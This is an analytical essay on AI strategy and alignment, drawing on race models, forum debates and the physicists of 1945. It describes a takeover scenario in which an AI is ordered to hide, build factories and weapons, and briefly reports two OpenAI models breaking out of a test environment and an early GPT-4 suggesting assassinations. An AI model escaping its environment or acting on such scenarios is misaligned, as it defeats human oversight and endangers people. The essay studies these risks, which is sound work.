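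The long discussion under *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* has similar gaps. Much of it is about whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage once many people own very capable AI. One participant, whose own plans depended on the answer, was astonished to know of no literature on the question, although political scientists have argued about the balance between offence and defence since the 1970s. This person's evidence so far was an old forum post and a 30-vote Twitter poll that favoured attack. When another commenter brought up nuclear deterrence, Herd replied that reintroducing mutually assured destruction might be a workable strategy and that he hadn't thought of it before, whereas a deterrence specialist would probably have started there.

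This is decent evidence that alignment researchers should defer to specialists on such questions, or at least read them. It is much weaker evidence that researchers should hand strategy over to them, which nobody in the thread proposes. Herd asks for pointers to coordination strategies. One commenter instead concludes that policy, rather than alignment, is likely to save humanity from extinction. That commenter thinks it is too early to help build aligned superintelligence and would rather push for a treaty.

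In another exchange, two alignment writers said they were out of their depth. One was "pretty sure" of being a better AI engineer than philosopher, and knew that many people understood AI policy better. But this writer had spent fifteen years thinking about AI and ethics, and had found that few policy people wrote much about which goals an aligned AI should have or what the political consequences of each might be. The other felt equally unqualified on geopolitics, but noted that the choice of goal affects the engineering, because an AI that follows instructions seems much easier to align than one with goals of its own. The choice is also political, because an AI that follows instructions leaves more power with whoever gives them.

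The second writer concluded that no single person is qualified to answer the whole question, so people with different expertise need to collaborate. The second writer then asked whether the first knew anyone who understood geopolitics and might take on the technical side too. The first writer did not, but was sure that many such people read the forum, and suggested that one or both of them write a post to see if a discussion started.

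Leopold Aschenbrenner was less hesitant. In 2024, after leaving OpenAI, he published *Situational Awareness*, an essay of more than 150 pages that predicted superintelligence by about 2030, an arms race with China and trillion-dollar computing clusters. *The AI guys meet national security*, a response by someone who feels qualified to comment on American politics and national security, points out that building on such a scale would require permits and environmental approval and raise antitrust concerns. Aschenbrenner seemed to assume that the ordinary rules of American politics would no longer apply by 2027 or so, which the critic thinks is as fantastical as his forecast for the technology. The critic also finds it strange that someone who expects the world to become unrecognisable within years still thinks China is the thing to fear.

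Aschenbrenner is weakest on the subject this critic knows best, and a machine-learning researcher could easily miss objections like these. But the critic is weakest on AI, which Aschenbrenner knows best. The critic admits to being "least qualified" to comment on AI's technical limits, yet writes of an "overwhelming likelihood" that Aschenbrenner is wrong about superintelligence, and relies on "basic common sense" to argue that nobody could control a superintelligence if it arrived. An official who took advice only from this critic would have little reason to prepare for one or to fund alignment research.

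One LessWrong commenter guessed that people's beliefs about the alignment problem explain about 90% of the variation in their AI strategies. Another replied that this isn't true of most groups. If the guess is even half right, a researcher who adopts a strategist's conclusions also adopts the strategist's beliefs about alignment, the one subject on which she shouldn't defer.

She would also have to decide which strategists to trust with her influence, and she couldn't be sure who would end up with it. Herd quotes Dave Kasten, who greatly respects American national-security staff but thinks they come in two kinds. Some have carefully managed deterrence for decades. The others are the sort who ran the Iran-Contra affair, in which Reagan administration officials secretly sold arms to Iran and used the proceeds to fund rebels in Nicaragua.

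The experts also disagree about policy. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher, criticizes a strategy that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and RAND call the "entente", in which the US and its allies would use a lead in AI to secure a lasting advantage. He argues that the strategy goes against US national-security interests, though he finds support for it among security people, AI safety people and technologists. Secret intelligence won't settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree partly about whether anyone could control the winning system.

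Researchers who speak up on politics may also damage their standing. Max Winga, who has written an appeal to AI experts, considers the Department of War's attack on Anthropic a symptom of experts "stepping out of their lane into partisan politics". But he objects to partisanship, and a researcher can advise on chip exports without taking a party's side.

### Fear of starting a military programme

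In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) warns that talking to governments could backfire. He predicts that if campaigners convince the US government that AI is the key to humanity's future and too dangerous to leave to private companies, it will develop AI for military purposes rather than regulate it to a halt. He thinks the government has done the same with every powerful new technology whose importance it recognised in the past hundred years.

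Landau-Taylor thinks campaigners have already made this mistake with entrepreneurs. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, met its founder at an event held by Yudkowsky's institute. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference about AI's dangers, and months later they helped found OpenAI. In 2013 Landau-Taylor asked two of the movement's leaders, including the head of MIRI, why their awareness campaign would help when it might inspire people to speed up the research. Both knew the argument and agreed it was entirely plausible. As he remembers it, neither gave him any reason to think the benefits would outweigh the risks.

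It is hard to know how much this history proves. DeepMind and OpenAI might have found money and inspiration elsewhere. Governments have also given up weapons. Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, but it had run for a quarter of a century by then, so the example supports Landau-Taylor's view at least as much as it weakens it.

Some people had been acting on this fear for years. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, one commenter says that "we" mostly stayed away from the government until two or three years earlier because of concern about military uses. Another, who had avoided posting about AI and tried to connect with people privately, says they might not have accomplished much, but "at least I didn't help OpenAI happen".

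Other commenters thought the fear had been a mistake. One wished the community had not believed this ten years earlier, because it might then have tried something that worked better. This commenter argued that military people are more used to thinking about adversaries and don't have a culture of moving fast and breaking things. The commenter also suspected that they are less likely than Silicon Valley's "smart nerds" to believe that replacing humans would be good, but admitted that it wasn't obvious either way.

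Someone else in the discussion estimated that $200 billion is spent on AI capabilities and $0.1 billion on AI safety. An extra $10 billion would multiply safety spending by about a hundred if it all went to safety, but would raise capabilities spending by only 5% if it all went to capabilities. The commenter inferred that a government that cared much more about both could speed up alignment more than capabilities. This depends on where the money goes, and Landau-Taylor expects it to go to weapons. A Department of War memo on AI strategy gives him some support, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

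In a March 2025 post, rushed out before the deadline for public comments on US AI policy, Herd wrote that he had met alignment people who were certain the government wouldn't intervene in time to matter, and others who were equally certain it would. Although he is "not remotely expert in government or law", he thinks that governments will probably want to control AI as capable as humans, and that existing American law would let them. They might not need to invoke it. In one of his scenarios, a couple of officials visit each leading company and ask to follow its progress, adding that they would hate to have to involve Congress. He expects national-security thinkers to take an interest before politicians do, because they think more about the balance of power.

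Herd thinks government control could help by reducing the number of separate projects, which would make it less likely that one of them loses control of its AI or uses it to attack. He also thinks governments are typically more patient than corporations. The US and China might even cooperate to keep the technology from spreading, as the US and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. But government control could also put enormous power in dangerous hands and make the race more hostile. Publicising the reasons for government control might be one of the few ways people who worry about AI can influence what happens, and Herd left open whether they should do it. He sent the government his views anyway because, he later explained, he expected officials to recognise AI's security significance eventually and hoped they might do so early enough to slow its spread.

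Warning officials about AI risk could also give rival states leverage over them. In a forum debate on whether the US military should take AI risk seriously, one participant cited Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966) for the idea that if powerful people in the Pentagon care about preventing something, foreign intelligence agencies can threaten to cause it and demand concessions. A rival state might, for example, threaten to run a reckless AI project unless Washington relaxed its chip controls. The threat would work only because American officials believed what alignment researchers had told them. Another participant thought the dangers of a garbled message could be managed without giving up, and wanted officials to decide in advance when an advanced AI system should be regulated as a technology with both civilian and military uses, as in the nuclear sector.

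Fear of backfiring is a poor reason to hand strategy to the security establishment, because doing so would draw its attention to AI, which Landau-Taylor warns against. If he is right, a researcher should say nothing and hope the Pentagon stays uninterested. He doesn't want the Pentagon to take over the problem, and would rather people worked on making government, universities and technology companies more competent in general, in case advanced AI arrives soon.

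Keeping quiet about AI's military value can only work while officials don't already know about it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they would overlook it unless alignment researchers pointed it out. Silence then prevents a military programme in at most one case in ten. In the other nine, officials learn about AI from the companies that sell it and hear nothing from the people who study how it fails. Silence would now conceal very little, because *Some Comments on Recent AI Safety Developments* reports that by August 2025 four leading AI companies had contracts with the US military. They were OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, whose contract alone was worth $200 million.

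Researchers can still choose what to emphasise when they talk to officials. Herd treats alerting governments to the power of controlled AI and alerting them to the dangers of misaligned AI as separate projects. In practice they may be hard to separate, because an AI that could overpower a state by accident could presumably also do it on purpose, and warnings about AI seem to have left OpenAI's founders with a strong sense of its power. One forum writer argues that the form securitisation takes (treating an issue as a threat to national survival) is not fixed, so people who care about safety still have a chance to influence it.

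A commenter on Landau-Taylor's essay suggested presenting AI to the US government as a race to solve alignment, with misaligned AI as one of the hostile powers. A general who accepted this framing would have a reason to fund alignment research. He might also have a reason to fund more capable models, since researchers like to test their methods on the most capable models available.

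## Can the technical problem be separated from the strategic one?

An alignment researcher probably can't do her own work well without a view on who will use the results, how fast rival developers are moving and who will read her papers, because such questions come up in the middle of technical work. Advice to leave strategy to others assumes that she can. There is much better evidence that strategy affects what her work achieves than that she should therefore work on strategy herself, though the two claims are easy to confuse.

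### Whom an obedient AI serves

A researcher who aligns a system has to align it with something. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-4 in two rounds, first to be as helpful as possible to users and then to be harmless. When a tester posed as an anti-AI radical, the version from the first round suggested assassinating leaders in AI and gave names and reasons. In one sense, it was better aligned with its user than the version OpenAI released. The paper calls the general difficulty the bad principal problem. The principal is whoever the system serves, and better alignment helps a principal who wants to do harm.

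Herd's 2024 scenario, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, extends this problem to the whole world. It has five steps:

1. The first very capable AI systems follow instructions. Herd thinks such systems are easier to build than ones that act on good values of their own. He also thinks the people in charge of AI projects would prefer them anyway, because they like power and like their own values better than humanity's average.
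2. Progress is gradual, so the first owner has no safe way to stop everyone else. The owner would have to sabotage rival projects by hacking them and then watch the world for new ones, which might fail or start a nuclear war.
3. The first owner holds back, and more people acquire AI that can improve itself.
4. Any of them can order an AI to hide, set up robotic factories, perhaps underground, and develop new weapons. Whoever does this first probably wins, so even an owner who wants peace has a reason not to wait.
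5. Somebody gives the order.

The risk of an attack depends heavily on the number of owners. Suppose each has a 1% chance per year of ordering an attack, independently of the others. The chance of at least one attack in a given year is then about 9% with nine owners, the number of states that have nuclear weapons, and about 63% with a hundred.

One commenter objected that the scenario contradicts itself. The first attacker can stay in control only by stopping everyone else from building a rival AI. If the attacker manages that, stopping rivals can't be very hard, and if it is too hard, somebody will soon build an AI that displaces the first. Herd agreed that the same capabilities would serve for taking control and for stopping rivals. But he replied that a successful attack could still be difficult and bloody, so decent people would put it off, while more selfish people would order it more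 readily. The worst AI owner would then tend to move first and control the future.

This reply explains why the wrong person might win, but not why the first owner would wait. Herd later changed his mind about that, adding to the post that the danger seemed so obvious that the first group or groups to control such AI would probably try to stop the rest before it spread, even at some risk. He thought a handful of systems under a few governments might coexist for a while, though not indefinitely. He now hoped that the first people to talk to a superhuman AI would see the problem and declare a worldwide moratorium. They would share the benefits to win over other governments, enforce the ban with as little force as possible, and use their obedient AI to work out how to build one with good values. Another commenter doubted that companies would try this, since it would mean hacking computers in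 other countries. The commenter thought governments were more likely to try, but pointed out that the United States had not attacked the Soviet atomic project before the Soviets had a bomb.

The scenario depends on attack being easier than defence, which nobody in the discussion established. But even if defence were easier, the choice of what to align an AI with would affect who has power. An obedient AI gives its owner more power, while an AI that acts on its own values takes power from the people who would otherwise give it orders. A commenter objected to the second kind too, because people disagree about which values are right and might be unable to correct a mistake. Another commenter said the technology industry already argues about this choice in different terms. The leading closed-source companies publicly favour AI that resists malicious use, while Meta and the open-source community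 promote AI that follows orders, including malicious ones.

The choice may not belong to researchers. In Herd's scenario, the people who run the projects make it. A commenter noted that anyone can strip the values out of an openly released model and leave it merely obedient, with little loss of capability. Researchers do control whether they take part. Herd believed that people could solve alignment, at least in the sense of making AI obey, but until he better understood the likely consequences, he wrote, "I'm not sure I want to keep helping with that project." He needed an answer to a strategic question before he could decide about his technical work, but he could have accepted a good answer from someone else, and he asked for one.

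### How competition limits safety work

Competition affects how much time researchers have. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI is safe as long as its capability stays below the level its developer can handle safely. Much safety research consists of studying and using current systems. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers get half as long with each system.

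A developer in a race also has a reason to skip precautions it already knows how to take. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far this would go when *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. When *µ* is large, differences in capability affect who wins much more than differences in safety do.

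A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The equilibrium is the safety level at which no team can do better by changing its own level alone. Suppose every team has chosen *s*, and one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*:

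- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning gives it an average payoff of *s*, while a rival's win gives it *s*(1 − *e*), so each extra win is worth *se*. The total gain is *εse*/*µ*.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by *ε*. The loss is *ε*/*n*.

The gain equals the loss when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If this comes to more than 1, teams take full precautions.

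Take two teams with *µ* = 0.5. At full enmity, *s* is 0.5/(1 × 2) = 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75%. Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. For the same two teams, the chances of disaster are:

| Enmity between the teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
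|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 73% | 42% |

In the model, less enmity between teams always lowers the risk of disaster. Knowledge of capabilities raises it, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close cuts safety until the rival would no longer gain by cutting further. Adding teams can also raise the risk. With five teams, full enmity and no knowledge of capabilities, the chance of disaster is 90%.

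The model does not include alignment research, but a small change can add it. Suppose researchers find a way to halve how much each precaution slows a team down, so that a team's score is *c* − *s*/2. The equilibrium safety level doubles, and at full enmity the two teams' chance of disaster falls from 75% to 50%, the same result as if diplomats had halved the enmity. If both happen, the chance falls to zero. The model therefore shows how researchers and diplomats could divide the work without coordinating, provided that somebody does the diplomacy, even though people could easily cite it to show that alignment depends on politics.

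Armstrong and colleagues admit that their model is crude. In it, every team is equally hostile to every other, goes straight to the equilibrium, and knows how safe it is. The model also leaves out governments, inspectors and the small accidents that might frighten people into slowing down. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that start from unequal positions, and finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the state that is behind leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up.

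*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a newer model that includes time. In it, three companies develop AI from the point where it automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months if they race and 69 months under a common rule that limits research. The chance of catastrophe is 75% in the race and about 4% under the rule. If every company had to raise the share of its computing power that it spends on safety from 5% to 25%, but could otherwise keep racing, the chance would fall only to 54%. If one company slowed down alone, its rivals would slow only part of the way.

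These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and set the companies' eagerness to win so that they would race at that speed. Safety spending has a weak effect largely because Gan assumes that half of what safety researchers learn requires no dedicated computing power and the other half has diminishing returns, so five times as much computing power makes them learn only 1.6 times as fast. If more money speeds up alignment research by more than that, slowing down matters less. Whether it does is a technical question, so a strategist would have to ask an alignment researcher.

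*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides a little evidence about how people behave in such races. It analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately but raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied. Contrary to the preregistered predictions, people did not play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a later, exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those ahead, though the statistical support for this was weaker.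 In the game, the risk fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI catastrophe would also harm others.

Good alignment work can lead a company to release a dangerous system, which Guest and colleagues call the dangerous valley problem. Suppose a company would earn $10 billion from a successful release and lose $20 billion in an accident, while everyone else would gain $30 billion or lose $1,000 billion. If the chance of an accident is 50%, the company expects to lose $5 billion and doesn't release the system. If researchers reduce the chance to 10%, the company expects to earn $7 billion and releases it, and everyone else can expect to lose $73 billion. At 1%, everyone can expect to gain. A researcher who reduces the risk only to 10% therefore makes the world worse off in expectation, unless a regulator can block the release.

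### Publishing alignment methods

The question of publication is harder for researchers to avoid, because anyone who finds a new method must decide whether to publish it, unless an employer decides for them.

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* argues that even states should publish their alignment methods. Suppose the United States develops a better way to detect deceptive answers from a model. If it keeps the method secret, its adversaries keep using less safe systems, and a loss of control anywhere could harm everyone. If it publishes, their systems become safer and the United States keeps its lead, since the method doesn't help anyone train a more capable model. In the essay's view, the gain in safety far outweighs the tiny loss of lead time.

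Some alignment methods also make models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer, makes models both better behaved and more useful. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* concedes this and suggests removing the details that would help with capabilities, and accepting a small strategic loss where this is impossible. This policy is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the essay's claim elsewhere that publication "costs nothing strategically". The essay's argument is strongest for methods such as monitoring systems and tools for inspecting a model's internal workings, which, according to the essay, add little capability.

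Guest and colleagues are more cautious. They want safeguards to progress quickly relative to capabilities, and suggest sharing some findings only with groups that work on reducing risk, perhaps through national AI safety institutes. Somebody then has to decide which findings to share and with which groups. A security official can judge whether a foreign institute would keep a secret, but would need a researcher's help to judge whether a training method would also speed up capabilities.

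Test results and warnings can affect a race too. In the 2013 model, two teams with an enmity of 0.25 go from no risk of disaster to 42% when they learn each other's capabilities, so publishing an evaluation that shows a company only slightly ahead could do harm. Armstrong and colleagues therefore consider keeping such knowledge secret, but note that secrecy can also interfere with building trust. Gan gets nearly the opposite result for a different kind of openness. If every company published all its capability findings at once, none could get ahead and the race would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The two results are compatible because the 2013 model covers teams that learn how capable their rivals are, while Gan's covers companies that also get their rivals' findings.

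*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a company that finds a real hazard and must decide whether to announce it. A warning helps people protect themselves, but competitors may also take it as a sign that the company has made progress and speed up. Companies with valuable leads therefore stay silent more often. Voluntary warnings still reduce the expected risk of accidents, and a confidential reporting channel that offers companies the same reward provokes rivals less than public warnings do. These results are encouraging for researchers who want to speak up, but they come from a model, not from records of actual warnings.

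Publishing a discovery can also give away something a government might have traded. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, analyse a pact in which the leading country shares some technical discoveries and the country that is behind agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology. The leading country has less to offer if its scientists have already published the discoveries. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on essential safety research, so a researcher who delays publishing until there is a deal could wait a long time.

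### The case for separation

Although all these choices have strategic consequences, many technical questions have the same answer whatever strategy one prefers. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, advise researchers not to treat differences of policy as differences of scientific scope. One of their examples concerns gradual disempowerment, the worry that people will lose influence little by little as AI becomes more important. A researcher with this worry might try to make chatbots flatter their users less, so that fewer people end up in a personal bubble, perhaps by giving models better access to facts and making them readier to contradict people. Another researcher with the same worry might object that this approach lets AI developers override what users believe. Although the two want different things from a model, either could measure how much a training method reduces flattery,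 and the other could use the result.

Jha and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that alignment is purely technical. They find that researchers use the word for at least three ideals: AI that does its tasks reliably, AI that doesn't worsen harmful social trends, and AI that doesn't take over. Reducing a model's false statements makes it more reliable, but someone who fears a takeover might oppose this without other safeguards because it also makes the model more competent. A technical-sounding definition can hide this kind of disagreement, so a measurement may be neutral even when the decision to make it was not. They advise researchers on how to describe their work but take no position on who should make strategy.

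In January 2018, *Global online debate on the governance of AI* (CarolineJ, 2018) invited LessWrong users to help write policy proposals. Ben Pace, Ngo's opponent in the debate about policy careers, guessed in reply that people's beliefs about alignment "determine ~90% of the variance in strategy". He added that strategy is misguided unless a technical understanding of alignment deeply informs it.

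Christiano doubted that this held for most groups. He saw a huge amount of disagreement among people with the same view of how hard alignment is. He thought more of the variation came from questions such as what different groups might agree to, how different kinds of conflict develop, and what happens inside an organisation whose commitment to safety is only nominal. In the discussion of Herd's scenario, for example, one commenter thought an international treaty could halt AI for decades by controlling the manufacture of advanced chips, while Herd thought the signatories would cheat. They disagreed about how states behave, and no alignment experiment would have settled that.

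Neither Pace nor Christiano measured anything, and they could both be right about different people. How much a belief explains differences in strategy depends on who is in the group. Those differences may come mainly from disagreements over alignment in a forum where most people have similar politics, but they have to come from something else in a ministry where nobody has thought much about alignment. Kaj Sotala, who also replied, thought alignment wasn't yet relevant to current policy at all, a view that was more plausible in 2018 than it is now.

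If Pace is right, strategists who know little about alignment will get most of their strategy wrong, and alignment researchers should be very reluctant to leave it to them. On Christiano's view, a large part of strategy is separate from alignment, and people can specialise in it. Even if that is correct, it would be odd for a strategist to ignore alignment, since whether an AI race is worth winning depends on whether anyone can control the resulting AI.

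### The 2025 dispute about institutions

In March 2025, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper argued in *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge* that alignment is enough for safety only if AI's wider effects on society cause no catastrophe and the people in control of AI are reliably benevolent and responsible. He compared AI to nuclear technology, which reliably produces energy or destroys cities when its users want it to, and he saw the remaining danger of nuclear war as institutional. He also thought that progress on alignment could speed up AI development and make misuse more harmful. He believed the field had the balance wrong and wanted it to concentrate on government capacity, transparency and preparation for disasters.

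Casper had made part of this argument earlier in *Avoiding perpetual risk from TAI*, where he wrote that the dangerous period would end only under a regime that is exclusive, benevolent, stable and successful at alignment. The first three conditions are mainly political.

Casper suggested that the field focuses on alignment because its members are mostly technical people who like well-defined problems, and because AI companies benefit when the public fears the technology more than it fears the companies that own it.

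One alignment researcher replied that Casper was arguing against almost nobody. The researcher worked mainly on technical alignment but often raised other problems in public, as did practically every alignment researcher they could think of. MIRI had moved from technical work to governance, and major funders and career advisers supported both. Casper answered that large parts of the field act as if technical success were enough, including most people who work on scalable alignment, interpretability and deception. The researcher found this circular, because people who do technical work will always look as if they care about technical work. Another participant did technical safety work because of comparative advantage but donated almost entirely to governance.

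The commenter has the stronger argument about what researchers believe. A researcher's job title is poor evidence of what she thinks is sufficient, and McAleese's estimates for 2025 put nearly as many people in non-technical as in technical work. But Casper said he was writing for the leading companies and their allies, and a headcount of the whole field doesn't show whether those companies have the right balance between the two.

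They also disagreed about how hard alignment is. Casper thought it more likely than not that existing methods were already good enough, and that any catastrophe would probably come from people who ignored the best safety practices of their day. That is harder to believe since two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in 2026. The commenter expected future AI to be much harder to align and thought the world needed both good practices and people to make sure developers follow them. The commenter compared this to research on dangerous viruses, where some people should design secure laboratories, others should persuade scientists to use them, and others should argue against the riskiest research altogether. Casper agreed that such laboratories are good to have and said his complaint was about proportion. The right proportion depends heavily on how hard alignment is, which gives Pace's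 position some support.

Another commenter rejected the word "neverending". The commenter thought greater intelligence would solve most coordination problems, so systems far more competent than humans would make today's institutional difficulties obsolete. On this view, the important period would last a few decades at most, and much of the handover to those systems would be a technical matter. Casper suspected that such views assume a small group will take over the world, and he worried that people could use them to justify harmful actions. The commenter denied making that assumption. Even if the commenter is right about the long run, humans must first get through those decades with their present institutions, and a race during that time could decide whether the smarter systems are aligned.

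### Being affected by strategy and working on it

An alignment researcher can accept that competition limits her time, and that her work will strengthen whoever owns the system, without becoming a strategist. Similarly, a dam designer needs to know how much water the towns downstream will use, but can get the forecast from someone else. A critic who thinks the researcher should become a strategist would also have to show that nobody else is doing the strategic work well enough, and that her contribution would be worth more than the experiments she gives up.

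Employers and governments mostly control whom an AI obeys. An alignment researcher can object or resign, and Herd's doubts suggest that she should at least find out what she is helping to build. She has even less control over the pace of competition. As in the modified race model, she can make safety less burdensome while others try to make rivals less hostile. She needs to switch to diplomacy only if it is going badly and she could improve it.

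When an alignment researcher decides whether to publish, she is making a strategic decision herself, or at least advising an employer who makes it. If she posts a training method out of habit, she may help a rival. Considering that risk might take an afternoon per paper and a conversation with someone who knows the field's competitors, which would leave her plenty of time to specialise. Only answering officials' technical questions would work badly here, because by the time an official knows enough to ask about her method, she may already have published it.

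## What happened when nuclear physicists faced the same choice?

People on both sides of the argument about AI cite the physicists who built the atomic bomb. In June 1945, two groups of them gave the US government opposite advice within five days of each other. Both groups recommended a policy after saying that they had no special authority on such questions.

### Two reports from June 1945

In May 1945 Secretary of War Henry Stimson set up the Interim Committee to study wartime controls on nuclear energy and what to tell the public later, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014) explains. Four physicists served as its Scientific Panel: Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, J. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi. Compton wanted other scientists to have a say. On June 2 he briefed the staff of the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the Manhattan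 Project to build the bomb. According to *The Franck Report and Its Critics*, the briefing set off a flurry of activity there. A committee of seven under James Franck, a Nobel laureate in physics, finished a report on June 11.

Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, wrote that the project's scientists did not "presume to speak authoritatively on problems of national and international policy". But they were among the few people who knew about a grave danger, and they thought this obliged them to make suggestions. Their argument ran as follows:

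1. The United States could not keep the bomb secret for more than a few years, because physicists everywhere knew the basic facts. Other countries might overcome the American head start in three or four years and draw even in eight or ten.
2. It could not corner the world's uranium either. The Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and almost certainly had some.
3. A larger stockpile would not make American cities safe, because an enemy could destroy them in a surprise attack.
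4. The best protection was therefore an international agreement, and the main obstacle to one was mistrust. Dropping the bomb on Japan without warning would make the mistrust worse, so the government should first demonstrate it in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations.
5. If an agreement was impossible, the government had even more reason to wait. Any use of the bomb, including a demonstration, would start the arms race, and a later start would give the United States a longer lead.

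Franck and his colleagues were more modest about how to enforce an agreement. They suggested rationing uranium ore or tracking every pound mined, but thought the problem needed study by statesmen and international lawyers. They wanted the country's top political leaders, not scientists, to decide whether to use the bomb on Japan, and wrote that the decision "should not be left to military tacticians alone". A military censor changed the last few words to a milder phrase about tactical considerations and blotted out another sentence.

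The Scientific Panel gave its own advice on June 16. Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, reported that scientists disagreed. They could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also advised telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the weapon beforehand and inviting suggestions on how to cooperate. They ended by disclaiming any "special competence in solving the political, social, and military problems" that atomic power raised.

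Whether a demonstration was practical was partly a technical question, but its chance of persuading Japan's leaders to surrender depended on Japanese politics, on which the panel had just said it had no special competence. That disclaimer did nothing to weaken the recommendation, because officials could quote the recommendation without it. On June 21 the Interim Committee agreed with the panel, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for technical information. The committee was less receptive to the panel's diplomatic advice, and thought President Truman should tell the Soviets only that the United States was preparing to use a new kind of weapon. On June 1 the committee had already recommended using the bomb without warning, so the panel probably confirmed a decision more than it caused one.

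The panel later gave Stimson its opinions on national security, along with its answer to the committee's question about future research (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945, *Letter from the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee*).

Some of the Franck group's strategic judgements were very good. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, while Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, had thought it might need twenty. The group did worse on a technical forecast, expecting bombs equal to 20,000 tons of TNT in about ten years. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki two months after that forecast was roughly that powerful.

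The Franck Report's plan for a world without an agreement was much weaker. It proposed spreading industry and city-dwellers so thinly across the country that no area of 500 square miles would be worth attacking, and it put the area of the United States at six million square miles, about twice the real figure. It also predicted that an arms race would probably lead to war. That hasn't happened in more than eighty years, though luck may be part of the reason. Nobody can say whether a demonstration would have led to an agreement. Stalin already knew about the project from his spies, so how the United States announced the bomb may have mattered less to him than Franck and colleagues hoped.

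### Civilian control, the hydrogen bomb and Oppenheimer

After the war the physicists could campaign in public. In October 1945 the War Department backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have allowed serving officers to run atomic energy and imposed severe penalties for security breaches. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence supported it at first. Many younger scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos wanted civilians in charge and more freedom to do research. They formed associations, opened an office in Washington, briefed members of Congress and spoke to the press. In January 1946 the Chicago group asked the army to declassify the Franck Report, apparently to show that scientists had seen the political problems coming.

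The scientists largely won their campaign for civilian control. Truman came to support a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon, and in August 1946 he signed the Atomic Energy Act, which put five civilians in charge of a new Atomic Energy Commission. But Congress had added strict secrecy rules, which cut off most cooperation with Britain, and a committee to represent the armed forces. The civilians also went on building bombs. The American stockpile grew from about nine in 1946 to about 300 in 1950, so the campaign is poor evidence that a change of control slows an arms race. It is still good evidence that scientists can change who controls a technology, at least when they are famous, Congress knows little about the subject and there is a particular bill to defeat.

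Some of the same people worked on international control. In March 1946 *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, which Oppenheimer mainly drafted, proposed an international agency that would take over only the activities dangerous enough to threaten security and leave other research in national and private hands. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations, added penalties that no country could veto, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan.

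The Soviet test of 1949 started an argument about the hydrogen bomb, which would use nuclear fusion and might be a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence pressed for a crash programme. The Atomic Energy Commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, which was made up mostly of scientists and chaired by Oppenheimer. That October, all eight members present advised against a crash programme. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but that the existing type of bomb would be enough for retaliation. Six wanted the United States never to build it, because it might become "a weapon of genocide". The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it evil "considered in any light" and wanted to invite other countries to join in renouncing it.

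On January 31, 1950, after a meeting that lasted about seven minutes, Truman ordered the work to go ahead. He mainly asked whether the Russians could build such a bomb, and his advisers said they could. The committee's technical estimate held up well, since the United States tested a full-scale device in November 1952, after Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a better design. The Soviet Union tested a smaller thermonuclear bomb in 1953 and one comparable in design to the American device in 1955.

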